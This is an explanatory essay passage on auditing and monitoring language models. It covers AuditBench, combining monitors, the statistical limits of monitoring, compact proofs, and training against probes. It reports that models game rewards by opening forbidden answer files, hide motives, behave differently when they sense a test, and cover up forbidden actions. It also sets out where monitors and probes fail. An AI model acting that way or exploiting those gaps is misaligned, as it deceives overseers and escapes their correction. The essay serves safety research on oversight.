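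The lead of black-box tools also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion did best on models trained with documents, reaching 86.6 per cent on those with supervised fine-tuning, probably because raw text prompts led the models to reproduce text from those documents. A model with a real flaw may not have been trained on documents that describe it. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools may also have had an artificial advantage, since narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces in activations.

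Some white-box tools did better in later tests on a different model organism. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the reward-seeking Claude variant from the previous section, NLAs helped the agents find its hidden motive, but SAEs did not. The SAE had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. The NLA's results also depended on its layer, and one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not the motive behind them. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the old rules undervalued. This change makes the results harder to compare with earlier studies.

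### Is black-box access insufficient?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access. They were partly responding to companies that wanted to limit what auditors see. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

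One of their arguments is that black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. In a recent example, Help Net Security reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a reply from Opus 4.8 instead. An auditor who didn't know this could attribute Opus's answer to Fable.

White-box access lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities, and study its activations. AuditBench tested only activation analysis and steering, so its results don't show whether gradient-based attacks or retraining would have found more.

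AuditBench doesn't show that black-box access is enough, either. The best prompting tool failed in 42 per cent of audits, even with ten guesses. Text completion and prefilling also require more control than an ordinary chat window provides. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

The results weaken the assumption that more access automatically produces a better audit. In AuditBench, white-box auditors sometimes did worse than black-box auditors, even though they could use every black-box method, because they followed misleading readings when ordinary questions would have been a better use of their effort. Casper and colleagues' conclusion that deeper access allows more scrutiny still holds, but auditors also need the tools and skills to use that access.

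Their case for access to training data and documentation has held up better. In the tests with the reward-seeking Claude variant, agents that could search only its pretraining data often found the documents describing its flaw almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no further benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they mostly searched that later data. Finding the source of the flaw was easier than it would be in many real audits because the researchers had planted those documents.

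### Adding up the misses

Since each kind of evidence misses different things, developers can run several monitors and raise an alarm if any of them flags a case. The benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose a monitor of actions misses 20 of 100 harmful cases and a monitor of activations misses 30. If the misses are independent, the second monitor also misses 30 per cent of the first one's 20, so 6 of the 100 cases go undetected. If all 20 are among the second monitor's 30, all 20 still go undetected.

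| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Harmful cases missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% (independent) | 6% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

A developer can't determine which row applies from the two separate miss rates. To find out, the developer has to run both monitors on the same known violations and count those that neither flags.

Some pairs of monitors are more likely than others to miss the same things. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which is a problem when one GPT model monitors another. An SAE and an NLA that read the same activation vector will both miss anything absent from it. A monitor that reads actions and one that reads activations have less in common, but both could still miss a harmful action that looks harmless and that the model represents as harmless.

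The sum also assumes that each monitor makes its own decision. In AISI's simulation, one monitor read the actions and the chain of thought together, and its misses rose from 19 to 51 per cent. If a second monitor had read the chain of thought separately, and either could have raised the alarm, the combined miss rate could not have exceeded 19 per cent. Separate decisions produce more false alarms, though, and two monitors that each flag 1 per cent of harmless cases will together flag up to 2 per cent.

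## What a reading or an intervention can guarantee

Running several monitors together reduces the number of violations that all of them miss, but a developer can count those misses only among violations that somebody has already found. Before releasing a model, the developer wants to know that it won't misbehave at all. Readings and interventions don't establish that, but they can support narrower claims. The table lists six claims from weakest to strongest, using the example of a direction that an auditor thinks represents lying.

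| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The direction is active at this token | a dot product, compared with its usual range |
| Meaning | The direction represents lying | many kinds of labelled lies, and honest text that resembles them |
| Effect | Changing the direction changes how often the model lies | steering, with random vectors of the same length as a control |
| Dependence | The model's lies rely on the direction | ablation on ordinary prompts, and a search for other parts that do the same job |
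| Absence | The model represents nothing dangerous | a complete list of dangerous properties, and a tool that misses none of them |
| Safety | The model will not misbehave | knowledge of what it will do on every input it could receive |

### From a number to a cause

Activity is the only claim on the list that an auditor can be sure of, because anyone with the same weights, prompt and direction will get the same dot product, apart from rounding. But a reading of 3 is unremarkable if harmless text usually gives readings between 2 and 4.

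Evidence about what a direction means is limited to the kinds of examples used to test it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes that had an AUC above 0.96 on several test sets, but a probe trained the same way on another model had an AUC of 0.374 on one kind of lie. There can be good evidence that a direction separates lies from honest answers in particular datasets without good evidence that it is the lying direction. Nobody can confidently label examples of a property that the model never writes about, so the evidence for such a property has to be indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their readings of unspoken evaluation awareness with other interpretability tools and by varying the prompts.

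Researchers can demonstrate an effect with a controlled experiment if they test enough scenarios. In the earlier example, a model misbehaved in 3 per cent of scenarios with random vectors and in 7 per cent when researchers suppressed evaluation awareness. With 100 scenarios in each condition, the margin of error on this difference of 4 percentage points is about 6 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 1,000 scenarios in each, the margin is about 2 points. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the model, layer, steering strength and prompts tested, and it doesn't cover other changes the steering caused.

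A behaviour usually depends only in part on the latents that an intervention removes. When McKenzie and colleagues ablated 26 latents in Llama-3.3-70B, the model recovered in 2.8 per cent of steered answers, down from 3.8 per cent, so about a quarter of the recoveries depended on those latents.

Showing that a behaviour does not depend on one part of the model is harder, because other parts may be enough to produce the behaviour without it. For example, a model might answer "yes" whenever the sum of two entries in h is above 1. If both entries are 2, setting either one to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the answer stays "yes". An auditor who tested the entries one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although setting both to zero changes the answer to "no". With 1,000 latents there are 499,500 pairs to test, and finding the dependence may require ablating more than two latents at once.

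OpenAI's work on the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o goes further down this list than most, because the researchers steered the model both towards the latent and away from it. But a low reading on that latent would be weak evidence against other flaws, such as the deceptiveness of the model they trained to cheat on coding tasks.

### When no reading finds a danger

An auditor who wants to show that a model represents nothing dangerous needs a tool that finds everything the model represents. An SAE can miss a property because it remains in the reconstruction error or disappears through absorption. The dictionary may also be much too small. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but suggests that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The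 billion is a guess, but if Claude 3 Sonnet contains that many, the SAE found about 3 per cent of them, and an SAE that found 99.9 per cent would still miss a million.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether 99 or even 99.99 per cent would be enough. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it.

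This idea is reasonable, but current tools are far from making it work. Running a model on an SAE's reconstructions is a rough version of it, and this made GPT-4 much worse at predicting text, even with Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. Another comment on the essay estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model they were meant to explain. A third pointed out that a reconstruction can carry unexplained information in the exact values of its latents. If a latent labelled "politeness" has a value of 3.2 in one case and 3.7 in another, later layers can use the difference even if the researcher thinks of both as "polite".

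The claim that a model has no representation of deception is probably also false for any capable model, including a harmless one, because a model must represent deception to summarize a crime novel or warn a user about a scam. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses that representation to deceive people, which depends on inputs and combinations of latents that the auditor hasn't seen.

Even a model with no dangerous representations could cause harm by mistake. For example, an agent might mistake a live database for a test copy and delete it. Its activations might represent the deletion as routine tidying, so an accurate reading would show nothing dangerous. Restricting what the agent can do is better protection against this kind of accident, because an agent without permission to change the live database can't delete it, whatever its activations contain. Research on AI control, which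 looks for safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them, relies heavily on such limits.

One confirmed case of deception therefore shows that the model can deceive, but a thousand readings without any sign of deception don't show that it never will. For this reason, Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. One commenter on his essay doubts that it can do even the former, because evidence from activations alone may not persuade other people. Auditors can answer that objection when a reading leads them to something anyone can check, as it did with the malformed training examples that caused Claude's unexpected Russian.

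### No alarms in 3,000 cases

If a monitor raises no alarm on 3,000 conversations chosen at random from real use, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true alarm rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent when p is above 0.0998 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same limit. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million conversations without an alarm.

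This is a limit on alarms, whereas the developer cares about misbehaviour. If m is the rate of misbehaviour and d is the share of it that the monitor detects, then alarms occur at a rate of at least m × d, and

m ≤ 0.1% / d

The limit on misbehaviour therefore depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate, d | Upper limit on misbehaviour | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11% | about 1,050 |
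| 50% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 0% | none | no limit |

A developer can estimate d by testing the monitor on known examples. If it catches all of 50 known lies, the same reasoning gives a detection rate of at least 94 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence. But that figure applies only to lies like those 50. The recall of the earlier deception latent fell from 90 to 20 per cent when the mix of lies changed. A developer can't test the monitor on a kind of misbehaviour that has no labelled examples. The detection rate for it could be zero, in which case 3,000 conversations without an alert would set no limit on how often it occurs.

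A real monitor would rarely produce so few alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would produce about 30 in 3,000 harmless conversations. The developer could raise the threshold until the alarms stopped, which would also lower the detection rate, or ask people to review every alarm and count only the confirmed ones. If people review the alarms, d has to include their mistakes. For example, if the monitor catches 95 per cent of violations and the reviewers recognize 80 per cent of those, the combined detection rate is 76 per cent.

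The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 cases are independent. Auditors often write a few scenarios and generate many variations of each. If the model reacts the same way to every variation of a scenario, 3,000 prompts built from 30 scenarios count as only 30 independent cases, and the limit on the alarm rate rises from 0.1 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

A change in the inputs is harder to allow for. The limit covers only the conversations the developer sampled from, so it no longer applies once the model gets new users, new tools or longer tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a phrase that appears once in ten million conversations. The developer's limit is still correct, but someone who knows the phrase can make the model misbehave every time. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. If a model behaves differently when it represents a conversation as a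 test, then tests are not a random sample of its behaviour in real use, and running more tests doesn't help.

A violation rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. If an agent takes 1,000 actions to complete a task, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being a violation, about 63 per cent of its tasks will include at least one violation.

### What a proof would need

A mathematical proof could cover every input in a defined set, rather than a sample. It would need exact definitions of the inputs and of acceptable behaviour, and a calculation from the model's weights that anyone could check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) gives such proofs for very small transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers.

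The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which a computer can easily check. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to reduce the computation needed. In these models, larger numbers get more attention, and the model outputs the number that gets the most. A proof can calculate the strength of this tendency from the model's weights, then check whether the other numbers could ever outweigh it.

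One group contains all inputs in which 60 appears once and the other three numbers are at most 50. If the weights show that attention to the 60 gives the right answer a lead of at least 3 points, and that each of the other numbers can reduce the lead by at most 0.5, then the right answer always wins by at least 1.5 points. This one calculation covers 530,604 inputs without running the model on any of them. If the right answer loses in the calculated worst case for a group, the proof counts the whole group as wrong. Counting only the remaining inputs as right gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the true accuracy may be much higher.

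Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for such proofs on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and explanations that matched the mechanism more faithfully gave tighter bounds. The bound is therefore a stricter test of an explanation than an automated score, because a proof has to allow for every case the explanation gets wrong. A plausible label for an SAE latent can get a good automated score even when it is wrong about rare cases.

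The main obstacle was the part of the model that the explanation left out. Suppose 100 leftover terms each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1 points. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total effect is typically about 1 point, so a lead of 5 points is safe in practice. But unless the proof can show that the terms cancel, it has to allow for all of them lowering the lead, by 10 points in total, and count an input with a 5-point lead as wrong. In a model with many layers, the leftovers from each layer also affect the next, so these worst cases multiply.

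This is harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so running them all is impossible. A compact proof would need an explanation of nearly the whole model, and it would also have to limit the effect of whatever an SAE failed to reconstruct. Also, "does not deceive the user" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest number". Researchers could instead try to prove that a probe's reading stays below a threshold, which is easy to define, but the probe might still miss the deception.

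### Amodei, Nanda and two changes of direction

Without a proof, researchers disagree about how reliable interpretability could become. Amodei took the optimistic view in 2025, arguing that a model's outputs are poor evidence about deception because a deceptive model may also lie when questioned. His long-term aim was a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again.

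He said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He worried that this would be too late, because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Finding "most model problems" is a more modest goal than a guarantee, and its deadline hasn't passed, but published results are still well short of it. Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder usually failed to find the motive planted in a Claude model, and the most successful methods in AuditBench used prompts rather than activations. Human researchers with full access have done better on some real problems, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

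Nanda shared the optimistic view until 2025. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to. He agrees that a deceptive model could fake its outputs, but thinks people who stress this often overlook equally serious problems with reading its activations. He doesn't expect either approach to become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, unless there is a breakthrough. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He makes an exception for research done by large numbers of advanced AI systems, whose results he says he can't predict.

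He concludes that developers should combine many imperfect methods. Even a weak reading is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the other monitors, and researchers can use interpretability to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then check these in other ways. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes himself as a convert to probes, which he calls boring but effective.

One comment on his essay makes a good case that academic tests could underrate interpretability. Companies train their products to sound friendly and harmless much more heavily than researchers train their experimental models. If companies don't put the same pressure on activations, a commercial model's activations could be more trustworthy than its outputs, even where outputs do better in a study. But companies may train the activations too.

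The essay also recommended reading the chain of thought as an easier way to make progress, but a commenter objected that this might not work on the models that most need monitoring. That objection looks stronger now. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's report that monitoring the chain of thought works less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

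Two of the largest interpretability teams have changed what they work on. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear result that stand in for the real goal, such as finding the flaw in a model organism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

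Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. On 3 December 2026, he announced that the team was focusing more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are monitoring for misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does basic science.

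Lindsey's main reason is that the need has become urgent. Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models represented at the time. As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will also depend more on their activations. None of this requires a guarantee or shows that full understanding is impossible. Finding the causes of real failures is also close to the diagnosis that Amodei had in mind.

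Some people still expect much more. After Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main job, an OpenAI employee wrote that alignment could start to become a "normal science". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work important but the excitement excessive, because the work doesn't show that researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. A compact proof would also require much more than knowing the main job of most neurons.

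### Rewarding a model for its activations

So far, the readings have served only to observe a model. Developers could also use them in training by lowering a model's reward when a probe detects something undesirable. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* described a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. On 5 November, the company presented a method that uses such probes as part of the reward.

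A simple version of the idea is

reward = score for the answer − β × probe reading

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that a model can solve a problem honestly 40 per cent of the time, or copy the answer from a file and always be right. If correct answers score 1, ordinary training gives copying an average reward of 1 and honest work 0.4, so the model learns to copy. Now let the probe read 0.9 when the model copies and 0.1 when it doesn't, and set β to 2. Copying then earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while honest work earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

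Goodfire tested its method on a real version of this problem. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that the researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Penalizing the probe's reading of reward hacking reduced the rate to nearly zero.

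The effect also carried over to a different task, solving chess problems. The model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time, while the model trained with it did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Penalizing a reading of sycophancy made a model less likely to agree with users, and the method could discourage medical-image models from relying on misleading clues.

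These results are striking, but the models were only about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the paper, expects the method to work better on larger models because they represent concepts more cleanly, but Goodfire has not yet tested this. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its practical value will depend partly on whether the benefits justify the human work of finding and interpreting the right patterns. Goodfire rents its tools to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the method's value. Booth's article appeared in TIME, whose owner runs Salesforce, a Goodfire investor.

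Some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo because it may make those signals unreliable. Such training can shift the model's representations, so a lower probe reading afterward could mean either that the model cheats less or that the probe has become worse at detecting cheating. In the puzzle experiment, researchers could tell the difference by checking whether the model opened the file. But developers who can see the model open the file can also penalize that directly. The method would be most valuable for cheating that leaves no such trace, where developers would have much more trouble confirming that it had worked.

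Fel replies that a changed pattern isn't necessarily lost. In Goodfire's experiments, recalibrating a probe could make it detect the pattern again, and Fel thinks more advanced statistical tools could help where that fails. But recalibration needs new examples of the behaviour, which someone has to identify without relying on the old probe. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, also considers the loss of monitorability an unsolved problem, though he thinks the method could be one of the biggest advances in alignment if the company succeeds.

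The objection also applies to Amodei's brain scan. A second scan is good evidence that a treatment worked if the treatment targeted the illness, but weaker evidence if it targeted the scan. A developer who trains a model on a probe's readings can no longer use the detection rate measured before training, and the limits calculated from 3,000 quiet conversations no longer hold either. To set new limits, the developer has to measure the probe again on misbehaviour confirmed by other means, or use a monitor that wasn't used in the training.
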